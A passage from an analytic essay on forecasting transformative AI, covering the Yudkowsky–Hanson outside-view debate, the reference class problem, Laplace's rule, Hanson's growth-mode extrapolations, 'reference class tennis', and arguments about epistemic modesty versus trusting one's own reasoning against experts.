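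Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have handled the arrival of human intelligence, using only ideas that someone could have tested beforehand. Hanson granted that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His rule protects forecasters from many bad theories, but it would also have left them unprepared for some of the largest events in history.

The first self-copying molecule was Yudkowsky's most extreme example of such an event. For billions of years stars and planets had formed without passing anything on to their successors, and no trend in their history suggested that squirrels would one day exist. But he admitted that if he had been observing at the time, he might have done no better, expecting the molecule to spread to the walls of its tidal pool and stop there. So although past trends were a poor guide in this case, the example doesn't show that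 causal reasoning would have succeeded.

Hanson also had a psychological reason for caution. In November 2008, while the debate was still going on, he wrote a post, later included in Arjun Panickssery's online selection *Our Thinking*, about experiments showing that people think about far-off events more abstractly and with more confidence in their theories. In one experiment, students were more confident that a study would confirm the theory behind it when they expected the study to take place further in the future. Hanson concluded that people are primed to see history as a march towards a global conflict with alien opponents, just as some theory predicts, and to neglect the messy detail. He added that a bias towards seeing things a certain way doesn't mean that they aren't that way.

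Hanson kept making this complaint for years. In *Vet Abstractions* he says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they use untested abstractions. He says he enjoys the company of rationalists because they have an unusually strong taste for abstraction, but he thinks the same taste leads them to trust their abstractions too much. He suggests testing an abstract claim on examples where it should apply, or comparing the results of two abstractions that apply to the same cases. He admits that there is no general method.

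### The data set nobody has built

Evidence on how well causal reasoning has done when it was lopsided and contradicted a trend could settle much of this. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky wondered what the historical record looked like in such cases. He found it hard to think of a single example, but added that perhaps he didn't know enough history.

In a later LessWrong discussion, a sceptical commenter asked whether any evidence showed that the weak inside view beats chance in the cases it is meant for. Hanson thought it was a good question and said he wanted data listing topics at particular dates, the forecast each style of analysis suggested at the time, and what we now think about who was right. He was "pretty skeptical" of the weak inside view but said he would defer to such data. He also pointed out that he was proposing to take an outside view of which view was more reliable.

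Nobody seems to have compiled a record of how often this sort of inside-view reasoning predicted outcomes correctly. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed a related exercise in which each side would write down its assumptions about how much further improvement a given investment in intelligence produces, then state which assumptions history had ruled out. That would show whether a theory fits the past, but people can usually adjust a theory until it does. It wouldn't show how often the reasoning had been right in advance.

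Tetlock's long-run studies come closer to answering the commenter's question, since they score forecasts that experts made in advance. But they can't answer it either, because they don't separate questions where the underlying causes changed from those where they stayed the same. Researchers can't easily use other old forecasts instead, because Muehlhauser found that most of them were vague.

Scoring the weak inside view would also require a base rate, and the researcher would have to choose a reference class to get one. Suppose a researcher finds forty old causal arguments that some technology was about to speed up, and fourteen of them (35%) came true. If only one technology in ten sped up over a comparable period, the arguments were right three and a half times as often as random choice would have been. They did worse than random choice if half of all technologies sped up. The researcher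 would also have to classify the arguments without knowing how they turned out, since it is tempting to decide afterwards that the failed ones were never lopsided.

### Engelbart, time-sharing and the AI of 2008

Without such data, individual cases can at least show how the method succeeds and fails. Hanson offered the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case, and it supports both sides. In 1962 Engelbart argued that people could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. Six years later his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He had little precedent to go on, but by reasoning from what computers could do, he foresaw in some detail what millions of people would use decades later.

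But Engelbart also expected a team that kept improving its own tools to go far, and his didn't. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson noted that the team's tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. His explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky thought the feedback from better tools to better tool-makers had been too weak. Both explanations fit what happened, but both came decades later. Engelbart had reasoned his way to a correct prediction about the tools and an overly hopeful one about the team, and in 1962 nobody could easily have told which to believe.

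Engelbart is also famous because he was right about so much. A fair test would include everyone who argued as carefully about computers in 1962, and most of them are forgotten.

A clearer failure comes from the 1970s, when many people expected everyone to share time on a few huge computers because processor time was the main cost of computing and was cheaper on bigger machines. Hanson, who used the case as a warning, pointed out that they had ignored the administrative trouble of sharing a machine. People bought personal computers to escape that trouble, even though processing cost more on them. The forecast was loose and qualitative, and the evidence must have seemed to favour it heavily at the time, so it came close to meeting Yudkowsky's conditions. The forecasters' simple causal claim was also true, but they had left out a factor that mattered more. Decades later, much of the world's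 computing did move to huge shared data centres, so anyone who had made the forecast without giving a date could now claim to have been right.

Yudkowsky made some causal predictions about AI itself in a post of 3 December 2008. He was arguing against a future, which he attributed to Hanson, in which many specialised AI systems trade knowledge and skills. He argued that human abilities draw on many cooperating parts of the brain, so an AI that could do something like biology research as a person does would also be able to learn many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can also make light bulbs. He excepted programs such as Deep Blue, which beat people at chess in an inhuman, specialised way. His prediction has held up well. The systems that now help most widely with research are general-purpose language models that also write code, letters and school essays.

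In the same post he argued that it would be very hard for AI systems to share what they had learned, because programs with different designs would store their concepts in forms that other programs couldn't read. Developers could get raw data off the shelf, he wrote, but "you will not buy any preprocessed cognitive content". He allowed that this might change drastically, and it did. Developers now routinely download and adapt models that others have trained, and they often train new models on the output of older ones. Systems with quite different designs can also pass each other instructions and results in ordinary English.

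Yudkowsky had given a causal reason for the failed prediction, but he also relied heavily on how things stood in 2008, repeating that this kind of sharing didn't happen "in today's world". AI developers later began training very large networks on huge amounts of text, and a generalisation about the older programs no longer applied. Yudkowsky had warned Hanson against this same mistake two weeks before making the prediction.

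## How the choice of reference class decides the forecast

Anyone who takes the outside view must choose a reference class, and every case belongs to many. Philosophers of probability were arguing about this long before LessWrong existed. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both figures apply to an Englishman with consumption, and they lead to opposite advice.

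Measuring the two figures more carefully would not reveal John Smith's prospects. Suppose only ten in every thousand English residents of Madeira have consumption. Whether all ten recovered or all ten died would change the figure for Englishmen by at most one percentage point. If few of the consumptives are English, the figure for consumptives is just as uninformative about him, and his prospects could be anything from hopeless to excellent.

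In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised forecasters to use the narrowest class for which they can compile reliable statistics. For John Smith, that class is English consumptives in Madeira, and if there are too few of them, someone has to collect more cases. The rule suits an insurer with a million policies, but each detail added to match a person more closely leaves fewer cases in the class, until it contains only John Smith, whose outcome nobody knows yet. Reichenbach left it to the forecaster to judge how many cases are enough.

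The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every informative theory of probability faces the reference class problem, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief. In his view, John Smith has one probability of recovering given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and both can be correct without contradiction. But Hájek concedes that John Smith still has to choose which probability to act on, and AI forecasters face the same choice.

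### Classes with no successes

The simplest estimate from a class is the frequency k/n, where k is the number of successes among n past cases. If nothing in the class has ever succeeded, the frequency is zero, whether the class has five members or five thousand. Zero is a strange forecast, because someone who believed it should accept a bet against the event at any odds, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence could raise it.

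The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an alternative in the eighteenth century. He treated the class as having some unknown success rate p and supposed that, before any data, every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After k successes in n cases, the best estimate for the next case is the average of the updated values of p:

∫ p · pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp ÷ ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

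After n failures and no successes, Laplace's rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next try. That is about 8% after ten failures, about 1% after a hundred, and about 0.1% after a thousand. The raw frequency is zero in all three cases, so it can't distinguish a short run of failures from a long one.

But the rule also gives a chance of one half when n is zero, which is absurd for most things that have never been tried. With a small class, the answer comes largely from this starting assumption. The answer also depends on what the forecaster counts as one case, which matters in Tom Davidson's later adaptation of the rule to AI timelines. Neither formula helps the forecaster choose the class.

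### A success rate of zero

In 2010 a LessWrong poster called taw argued against much of what the site's readers believed by placing their beliefs in reference classes with no successes. One was belief in the Singularity, which readers usually took to mean the arrival of AI that improves itself. taw assigned it to the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", which was huge and had a success rate of 0%. Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, fell into the class of things promising eternal life, which also had no successes. taw invited readers to find a convincing class in which the Singularity was highly probable and doubted that anyone would.

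Laplace's rule puts the chance only slightly above zero. If 200 past beliefs in a coming new world have failed, the chance that the next one comes true is about 0.5%, and if a thousand have failed, it is about 0.1%. Anyone who accepts this reference class should still think the Singularity very unlikely.

The weakness is how taw chose the class. One reader pointed out that it was defined by the feature that would be new. Any technology still in development offers something nobody has had before, so a class defined by that feature has no successes, and the same argument would have ruled out aeroplanes in 1900. If cryonics is instead classed with attempts to prolong a patient's life, or to preserve something valuable until someone can restore it, the success rate is well above zero.

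Some classes also could not contain a prediction that came true even if the danger were real, because nobody would be left to count a catastrophe that killed everyone. This doesn't explain the lack of successes among predictions of good outcomes, which people would have noticed if they had come true, and taw's class contained both kinds.

Another reply argued that the belief that the world will stay as it is also has a success rate of 0%, because everyone who predicted it has been wrong. But taw had never predicted a static world. Someone can expect plenty of change and still doubt that it will take the form of superhuman AI, and the failed prophets had not predicted most of the changes that did come.

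One commenter gave examples in which a crude base rate had beaten detailed arguments over long periods. People expected coal to run out in the 1890s and food in the 1960s, and the details supported them each time, but growth continued at 2 or 3% a year. Pundits have also announced many permanent political majorities that did not last. Yudkowsky suspected the commenter of choosing cases in which the past pattern had continued. He replied with nuclear weapons, powered flight, the Moon landing and the internet, which someone reasoning that "it has never happened" would have failed to predict. He had also chosen his examples by how they turned out, so the exchange shows only that both kinds of error happen.

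### An economy that doubles in weeks

Hanson chose a class that led to a very different forecast. In his June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity*, he complained that nearly everyone writing about the subject imagined the details of how it might happen. He looked instead at the long history of growth, in which he saw steady rates interrupted by a few jumps to much faster ones.

The numbers come from Hanson's own paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). It uses 54 estimates of world output from two million BC to the present, most of them compiled by the economic historian Brad De Long. There are no records of output for nearly all of that time, so De Long inferred it from population, assuming that people lived close to subsistence. Hanson fitted the estimates with a curve made of a few growth modes. Output doubles at a fixed interval within each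 mode, and occasionally a faster mode takes over.

He joined the modes either by adding them or, as he preferred, by combining an old mode x and a new mode y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). Setting a = 1 gives a plain sum, and a larger a makes the switch to the new mode more abrupt. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the abrupt change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry, which was so gradual that industry would overtake the older economy only in 2020.

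| Growth mode | Doubling time, modes added | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Early industry | 58 years | (no separate mode) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Possible next mode | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

To get the last row, Hanson assumed that the next jump would resemble an earlier one. He divided the present doubling time by the factor by which each earlier mode had sped up growth. In the preferred model, farming doubled about 246 times as fast as hunting. Dividing the present doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by 246 gives 1.3 weeks.

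In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, his reply to taw and Hanson, Yudkowsky (2010) seems to have combined doubling times from Hanson's simpler model with the forecast from Hanson's preferred one. He listed doubling times of 34 million years, 230,000 years, 860 years and 15 years, then reported that Hanson predicted a doubling time of one to two weeks. The listed figures imply speed-ups of about 148, 267 and 57 times, which would make the next doubling time roughly 5, 3 or 14 weeks. The preferred model starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years instead of 15.

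Hanson's popular account, *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), contains a similar gap. He wrote that past transitions had sped up growth by a factor of 60 to 250, that the economy now doubled in about 15 years, and that it might soon double in "a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those factors gives 3 to 13 weeks. Starting from 6.3 years gives about 1 to 5 weeks, much closer to his range.

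The 6.3-year doubling time is theoretical. Hanson explained that the actual doubling time was still about 15 years because the world was in the middle of a slow transition to the faster rate. On his formula, growth in 2020 should have been halfway between the farming rate and the full industrial rate, or about 5.5% a year. According to official statistics, annual world growth was only 3 to 4% in the years before the pandemic. Those statistics aren't quite the same data that Hanson fitted, but they show no sign that growth was moving toward a 6.3-year doubling time.

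Hanson's forecasts also varied considerably, although he used a single reference class. In June 1998, he told a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) to expect a doubling time "between one month and four years". In the 2000 revision he preferred 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and in the abstract of a later version he wrote of "days, not years". Four years is about 160 times as long as 1.3 weeks, and the difference comes mostly from how he joined the same few modes.

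The timing was no more certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as one of the earlier modes had, the simpler model put the next transition in 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, and the preferred model put it in 1976 or 1996. By 2008 Hanson was saying the economy seemed overdue for another jump.

Hanson called his estimate of the next growth rate "remarkably precise", which is suspicious because it rested on three past jumps. One of the three began with the growth of animal brains, which is not economic growth. The prehistoric data are also poor. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, someone who had built his own statistical model of long-run growth wrote that the data are so bad that fancy mathematics may add little to a verbal debate.

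Still, *A note on historical economic growth* quotes Hanson as saying that the forecast holds if one takes the growth modes seriously and if the next transition is like the old ones. He also gave a causal argument. Human labour earns most income, so machines that could do most mental work would remove the economy's main shortage. Factories could make these machines much faster than parents can raise children, and the machines would get cheaper as computers did. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post called the extrapolation numerology, which is unfair to the causal argument. But Hanson's forecast depends partly on that argument, and without it there would be little reason to connect a fourth jump with AI.

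### The origins of life and of human design

Yudkowsky showed that he could easily choose a reference class too. He could put self-improving AI in a class of enormous changes in how things come to be well designed, along with the appearance of life, which started natural selection, and the appearance of human designers, who work very differently from natural selection. Anyone who had expected business as usual before either event would have looked ridiculous, so a forecaster using this class should expect something drastic.

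Yudkowsky didn't think such comparisons proved anything. If one AI shot ahead of the rest of the world, people would say afterwards that it had been like the origin of life and unlike the invention of agriculture. If the whole economy accelerated instead, they would say the reverse. If nothing happened, they would compare the predicted change to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Nobody could tell beforehand which resemblance was right. He preferred to make loose causal predictions about AI itself.

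Hanson and taw both claimed to take the outside view, yet they disagreed much more with each other than Hanson did with Yudkowsky. One reader observed that an economy doubling every week or two would count as an explosion, and that Hanson and Yudkowsky differed mainly on whether it would start in one laboratory or spread through the whole economy. Depending on the reference class, a forecaster can conclude that a transformation has almost no chance of happening or that it is overdue.

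### "I'm taking my reference class and going home"

Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours its own conclusion, and the dispute is never settled. In the comments he accused people of searching selectively for a class that supports what they already believe, having reached that belief by causal reasoning at best and wishful thinking at worst. He thought that, either way, anyone who then cried "Outside view!" was hiding the step most likely to be wrong.

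Yudkowsky and Hanson gave an example of how the choice of reference class affects a forecast when they discussed whether aliens who picked up our radio signals would be dangerous. Hanson thought the obvious class was earlier contacts between separate peoples, many of which went badly. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't instead take the trend of those contacts growing more peaceful as technology advanced, and extend it to extremely peaceful aliens. He also suggested that since nobody seems to have consumed the stars, any aliens within radio range must be environmentalists.

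Yudkowsky's main complaint in the post was about stopping at the reference class. As he read them, taw and Hanson had claimed both that their class gave a good estimate and that considering further arguments would make it worse. To test this, he listed the evidence for each case without the labels "inside view" and "outside view". The studies of students' homework covered many students, each with a record of predictions and finishing dates, and showed that further details made their predictions more optimistic. For the Singularity, the evidence was four doubling times. Yudkowsky could see why a person might stop after the first list, but he found nothing in the second to justify stopping.

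The homework cases were similar enough that a forecaster could predict the next one from past results without knowing what caused them. Yudkowsky required that the past cases be "as similar to each other as they are to this new case", and that the forecaster choose the new case and the old ones by the same criterion. A commenter compared this with face-recognition software. If a new photograph lands in the middle of a cluster of pictures of Jack, the program can safely answer "Jack". If the photograph is equally far from pictures of Susan, Laura and Katherine, it is better to get more photographs or use another method.

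The dispute appeared earlier in the 2005 mailing-list thread that Hanson started. One participant argued that if a reference class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view. He said the curriculum team's class had worked because it was obvious. He was reluctant to list what makes a class obvious, since people would then use the list to defend classes that weren't. Another message took the opposite position, that you can do statistical analysis on any dataset, though some models will work better than others.

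Yudkowsky's condition is useful, but a very mixed class can pass it, because it compares how much the new case differs from the old ones with how much the old ones differ from each other. Self-improving AI may differ from hunting bands, farming villages and factories no more than they differ from each other. A forecaster can still use such a class, but should make a wide forecast, because its outcomes vary widely too. Yudkowsky's 2013 complaint, which *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes, is a stronger objection here. He said that people who rely entirely on a single class claim to know more than anyone could, such as that the next growth mode will have a doubling time of between a month and a year.

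The condition is also too strict if it means that forecasters should ignore classes that fail it. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters who used comparison classes tended to do better, even on questions that looked unique. They started from a class and then kept following the news.

### Predicting weak evidence

Hanson objected in the comments that he had spent more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments, so he could hardly be accused of halting conversations. He said that some kinds of argument tend to be weak, and that pointing this out is not an attempt to end discussion. He suggested comparing the track records of the abstractions each side used, including Yudkowsky's favourites, "intelligence" and "self-improving". Another commenter drew the distinction more sharply, saying that if Hanson thinks causal stories about AI rest on poorly tested ideas, he may fairly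 predict that the next one won't change his view much, provided he still listens to it.

Yudkowsky granted that Hanson didn't usually halt conversations but insisted that the 2008 post did. Hanson had written in it that people cling to inside views partly because these show off their knowledge, and had told readers to "expect to hear excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception. Hanson answered that he had warned against relying too much on inside views, not against exploring them. Yudkowsky thought this made little difference, since people could discuss his arguments but would lose prestige if they took them seriously.

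Hanson's reply is right as a general point, because any criticism of somebody's evidence takes away some of their prestige. But it doesn't justify that passage. If a writer treats every reason for an exception as an excuse, a reader has no way to present a good reason. The engineers in Yudkowsky's dialogue about the Moon landing also claimed, correctly, that their case was an exception.

Yudkowsky had also understated the evidence for the outside view. A commenter pointed out that it went beyond homework and Christmas shopping, since Tetlock had found that simple rules beat most political experts. Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Tetlock's book, said he would be suspicious of any rule constructed after the event. That objection doesn't apply to a rule such as "assume the recent rate of change will continue", which anyone could have followed at the time. But Tetlock studied ordinary politics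 and economics, so his result shows that experts' causal stories are often poor, not which reference class AI belongs to.

### A definition the opponent can't accept

Two years later Yudkowsky used the phrase against Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI might be a tool that gives people advice, much as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had just picked his own favourite reference class. When accused of doing the same, Yudkowsky listed three signs of reference class tennis: there are many possible classes and everyone has a different favourite; the new case is obviously less like the cited cases than they are like each other; and people cite the class in a tone meant to shut down argument, as if things always happen this way.

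One commenter noticed that, under Yudkowsky's definition of reference class tennis, anyone playing it must be reasoning badly. Karnofsky had said that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how useful reference class tennis could be, but under that definition he couldn't defend it, since whatever he defended would have to be something else. The commenter had grown fond of using the phrase against others and now planned to be more careful with it.

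The objection is sound, and Yudkowsky's answer largely confirmed it. When another reader asked how his three marks applied to Karnofsky, he said the first was obviously true and the third was present only in small, forgivable traces. He would argue strongly for the second, but he called it "a legitimate point of dispute". The second mark matters most, and it is what the two sides disagree about. A critic who calls an argument reference class tennis therefore still has to show that the new case differs from the old ones in a way that affects the outcome.

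Yudkowsky gave that definition in response to the charge that he had a favourite reference class too, made up of things that people understand best by ignoring how similar things have turned out. He replied that this was like calling atheism a religion or bald a hair color. He was right that declining to use a reference class isn't the same as using one, but anyone who declines still needs grounds for trusting causal reasoning on this sort of problem.

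### Several classes at once

In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute, proposed that forecasters use several reference classes instead of arguing over which one is correct. They would weight each class by its relevance, then adjust the result for known particulars of the case.

His example is choosing a restaurant on a first visit to San Francisco. Online reviews, a friend's opinion, and a general liking for Asian food together point to a Thai restaurant. Then somebody hands the visitor a fruit containing miraculin, a molecule that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of this evidence covers the fruit's effect, but a person who knows how the molecule works can tell that Thai food is a bad choice during that hour.

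Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that growth will jump in the way Hanson described. Taw's class, with Laplace's rule and 200 failures, gives 0.5%, while Hanson's might give 60%. Putting a tenth of the weight on Hanson's class and the rest on taw's gives 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or about 6%. Equal weights give about 30%. Two people who disagree about the weights in this way differ by a factor of about five, and neither can comfortably dismiss the possibility. If each had insisted on a single class, they would have differed by a factor of 120.

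The forecaster still has to choose which classes to include and how to weight them. Someone who wants a low forecast can add more classes of failed prophecies. One reader suggested deciding which outside views to consult before stating the question, which would prevent the worst abuses. This is hard to do for AI, because everyone in the debate already knows what each class implies.

Another reader raised a subtler problem with the averaging. The standard Bayesian method weights each model by the probability that it alone is true, so as data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the single closest model, even when a mixture would predict better. Monteith and colleagues (2011) found that averaging over mixtures of models did better in their tests. Likewise, a forecaster needn't assume that one reference class is the right one, because the arrival of AI could be partly like the Industrial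 Revolution and partly like a failed prophecy.

Later advice on LessWrong mostly builds on Muehlhauser's. In a comment on *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), its writer complained that people keep using reference classes that don't work well because they can't find better ones. *The Outside View isn't magic* recommends that anyone caught in reference class tennis look for a model with enough variables and data that the outside view has nothing to add. Such a model would settle the dispute, but nobody has one for advanced AI.

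Computer chips are a good test of Muehlhauser's step of adjusting for particulars. For decades, processors ran single streams of instructions ever faster, and the trend continued through several changes in the underlying technology. A forecaster working from those earlier changes would have expected it to continue through the next one. It stopped around 2004 because smaller transistors leaked too much current and gave off too much heat. Muehlhauser cited this as a success for the inside view.

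A commenter suspected hindsight. A researcher who was looking through the industry's published roadmaps for another project later posted findings in the thread. The roadmaps had described the leakage problems well in advance and given accurate dates for when these would become serious. They also warned of a "Red Brick Wall" that the industry might hit between 2003 and 2005, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it would. The roadmaps kept listing target speeds that proved far too high until the 2007 edition cut them sharply. Engineers who understood the causes knew where the trend was in danger, but they had overcome such obstacles before and apparently expected to do so again.

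## Reference classes applied to the forecaster

People also apply base rates to the forecaster instead of the event. Someone who expects AI to transform the world soon, when many economists don't, may hear that people who think they see what the experts miss are usually wrong. Taw's class of beliefs in a coming new world came close to this objection, but it still sorted predictions and not the people who make them. Written out with its premises, the argument runs:

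1. Alice believes something that most people who study the subject reject.
2. Most people in that position turn out to be wrong.
3. Alice's grounds for thinking herself an exception are just as common among the people who turn out to be wrong.
4. So Alice is probably wrong.

The argument doesn't mention what Alice's belief is about, so a listener who can't follow the technical dispute can still use it. Nobody seems to have counted how often dissenters are right, but letters from inventors of perpetual motion machines make the second premise plausible.

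The third premise is the weak point. Suppose one dissenter in twenty is right, so the odds that Alice is right are 1 to 19. If she feels certain, and the wrong dissenters feel equally certain, the odds don't change. But suppose she correctly predicted an experiment that the specialists got wrong, and dissenters who are right do that ten times as often as those who are wrong. Her odds rise to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%.

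### Pat Modesto

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when a person can reasonably claim to know better than the leading experts. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired the book and said the question had obsessed him as much as it had Yudkowsky.

In answer, Yudkowsky would split the class of people who disagree with experts by what the experts stand to lose if they are wrong. He doesn't expect to predict a 5% move in Microsoft's share price, because anyone who could would trade on it until the opportunity disappeared. But central bankers earn no large bonus when the economy does well, and nobody who hands out research grants loses pay for neglecting an important problem.

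Yudkowsky's book chapter *Blind Empiricism* (2017) discusses people who apply the outside view to themselves. One was a founder whose product Yudkowsky disguises as "Snowshoes". The founder expected his company to grow no larger than the average company in a related industry, "Flippers". Yudkowsky pointed out that customers used the two products differently and that Snowshoes had little direct competition. He asked how many people with older snowshoes would be better off with the new ones, but the founder thought this was too much like fantasy. Yudkowsky believed the founder was relying on the average company instead of a model of who would buy the product and why.

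Yudkowsky recommended making predictions before seeing results. He had asked to see the designs of AI experiments in advance so that he could test his own foresight, and was surprised when people objected. He suspected that they had come to see any theory as a sign of dogmatism. If a theory's advance predictions fail, its owner learns something about that particular theory that he could not learn from the average record of theorists.

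He called his accounts of these conversations unfair and biased, and one reader wondered why he hadn't spent an hour with each person to get them right. He also doesn't report how the Snowshoes company did. Another reader, Sarah Constantin, sided with the founder because she thought it sensible not to bet a company on an outsider's chain of reasoning about prices. She sets her freelance rates by guessing and seeing what clients will pay, but she fixes computer programs by thinking, because she is good at programming and "no kind of businessman at all".

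The fullest attack on the argument about Alice is *Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a dialogue written mostly in 2014. Yudkowsky imagines himself in 2010, when he had just begun *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel using J. K. Rowling's characters. A masked visitor from 2014 describes the novel's success, including more reviews than any of the other 500,000 Harry Potter stories on the largest fan fiction site. When asked for the chance of doing at least that well, the younger Yudkowsky says about 10%. A bystander named Pat Modesto says 0.1% and considers that generous.

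Pat calculates the odds from a reference class of 500,000 stories. Removing the 90% that are bad and the 90% of the rest that are uninspired leaves 5,000 serious rivals. If Yudkowsky can reach the top tenth of those, he has a 1 in 500 chance of being the best, and competition from other sites lowers it to 1 in 1,000. Yudkowsky instead gets his figure by imagining bets. He would happily bet on success at 20 to 1 but would be nervous about offering someone else 4 to 1, so he settles on about 9 to 1 (the square root of 20 × 4).

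Pat also multiplies the chances that Yudkowsky will stay enthusiastic (80%), write fast enough (50%), get the story in his head onto the page (25%) and learn quickly enough (50%), which gives 5%. Multiplying works for Kahneman and Tversky's building, which opens on time only if every condition holds. Yudkowsky objects that his conditions depend on one another, and that a writer who loses speed after finding an audience may still succeed. Ten conditions at 80% each multiply to 11%, so anyone can push a probability down by listing more conditions.

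Yudkowsky's main complaint is that critics can find a class that condemns anybody. Pat reminds him that being wrong feels just like being right, but people could say that to anyone, whether they were about to succeed or fail. A second critic, Maude Stevens, also claims to represent the outside view. Pat thinks that a useful contribution to AI safety would be easier than the novel, since hardly anyone works on AI safety. Maude thinks it would be much harder, because she counts everyone in computer science as a competitor. Yudkowsky thinks that such critics are really demanding a "hero license", meaning proof that a person has enough standing to attempt something important.

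Some of them surely are, but their motives don't settle whether the forecast is right. Pat has two good replies. No lottery ticket buyer, including the eventual winner, could convince Pat that they will win, and Pat would still be right to give each of them a tiny chance. People with bad theories of physics also say that they can't explain their reasons to outsiders.

Yudkowsky agrees that 0.1% isn't too extreme in itself, and that a story chosen at random deserves far less. His better answer is that he had read the most admired stories, and once he had seen how good they were, he learned little from the number of rivals. That is evidence against the third premise in his case. He gives a similar answer about overconfidence, though he admits that practice reduces it only on average. He cites a 1997 study by Stanovich and West in which 88% of participants were systematically overconfident,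 so 12% weren't, and he had practised and then tested himself.

The novel was that successful, and if Yudkowsky had published his 10% forecast in 2010, the outcome would have favoured it over Pat's by a factor of 100. But he wrote both forecasts afterwards, in an invented conversation, and authors who privately gave themselves 10% and failed have no reason to write such dialogues.

### The Bank of Japan

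The book's leading example of an outsider beating experts has the opposite problem, because the success is doubtful. In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky says he had thought the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy was costing the country trillions of dollars. He imagined replies, such as that the bank might have good reasons he hadn't thought of, and calls them "modest epistemology." In 2013 the bank changed course and began printing much more money. He reports that real growth then reached 2.3%, after a trend of falling output.

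Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that Japan's output had not been falling before 2013, except in the Great Recession. It grew about 2.0% in 2013, and he could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. Japan had no sustained rise in inflation until 2022, although the Bank of Japan was aiming for 2%. Barnett didn't think that printing money had been a mistake, but he pointed out that this case was one of the book's two main examples of knowing better than experts.

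Some readers answered that the bank hadn't gone far enough to test Yudkowsky's view. If so, the example isn't evidence that he was right. A modest person could also have held his opinion, since he took it from the economist Scott Sumner and other prominent economists agreed.

In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns that his method can easily go wrong, because a sloppy reasoner will find experts inadequate every time he looks, which is no better than being blind.

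### Lewis and the average of the experts

While Yudkowsky was publishing the book's chapters online, Gregory Lewis (2017) defended nearly the opposite position in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Epistemic modesty means moving one's beliefs towards those of peers or experts even when one's own reasoning disagrees. Lewis wanted people to give "scarcely any attention" to the view they personally find most persuasive, and to adopt an idealised consensus of experts in virtually all cases. He thought that rationalists and effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time) were especially short of modesty. He also posted the essay to LessWrong as Thrasymachus, where one reader worried that people would assume Yudkowsky was attacking only this strong version of modesty.

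His best argument concerns two equals who disagree. A blog post from the same month, *Epistemic modesty* (2017), describes the basic case as meeting someone exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as you, who also shares your starting assumptions. Suppose you give a claim 70% and the other person gives it 30%, and each of you has heard all of the other's reasons. A bystander who knows only that you are equally reliable should settle on 50%. You know that too, and can add only that one of the opinions is yours, which isn't evidence about the claim. If the other person is more reliable than you, you should move more than halfway, and if a hundred such people disagree with you, your own opinion should get almost no weight.

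Unlike the bystander, though, you have seen the arguments. Philosophers who write about disagreement use the example of two friends splitting a restaurant bill. If one calculates a share larger than the whole bill, nobody should average the two answers, however good that friend usually is at arithmetic. Lewis's argument is stronger when each side has only the feeling that its own case is better, since each would feel that way whoever was right. Disputes about AI contain many clear errors and many cases where each side has only that feeling.

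Lewis also appeals to the wisdom of crowds. If n people make estimates whose errors have variance σ², and the errors are independent, their average has variance σ²/n. Experts who trained on the same textbooks tend to make the same mistakes, however. If c is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the variance of their average is

σ² × (c + (1 − c)/n)

If the errors of a hundred experts have a correlation of 0.25, the variance of their average is about 0.26σ², where σ² is the variance of one expert's error. Their average is then only about as accurate as that of four independent experts. An outsider who was as accurate as one expert, but whose errors were unrelated to theirs, should give his own estimate about 20% of the weight. If the hundred experts were fully independent, he should give it about 1%. If the experts' errors were correlated but his were typically twice as large as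 an expert's, the weight would fall from 20% to about 6%, and it would be lower still for a crank, whose errors are independent but very large.

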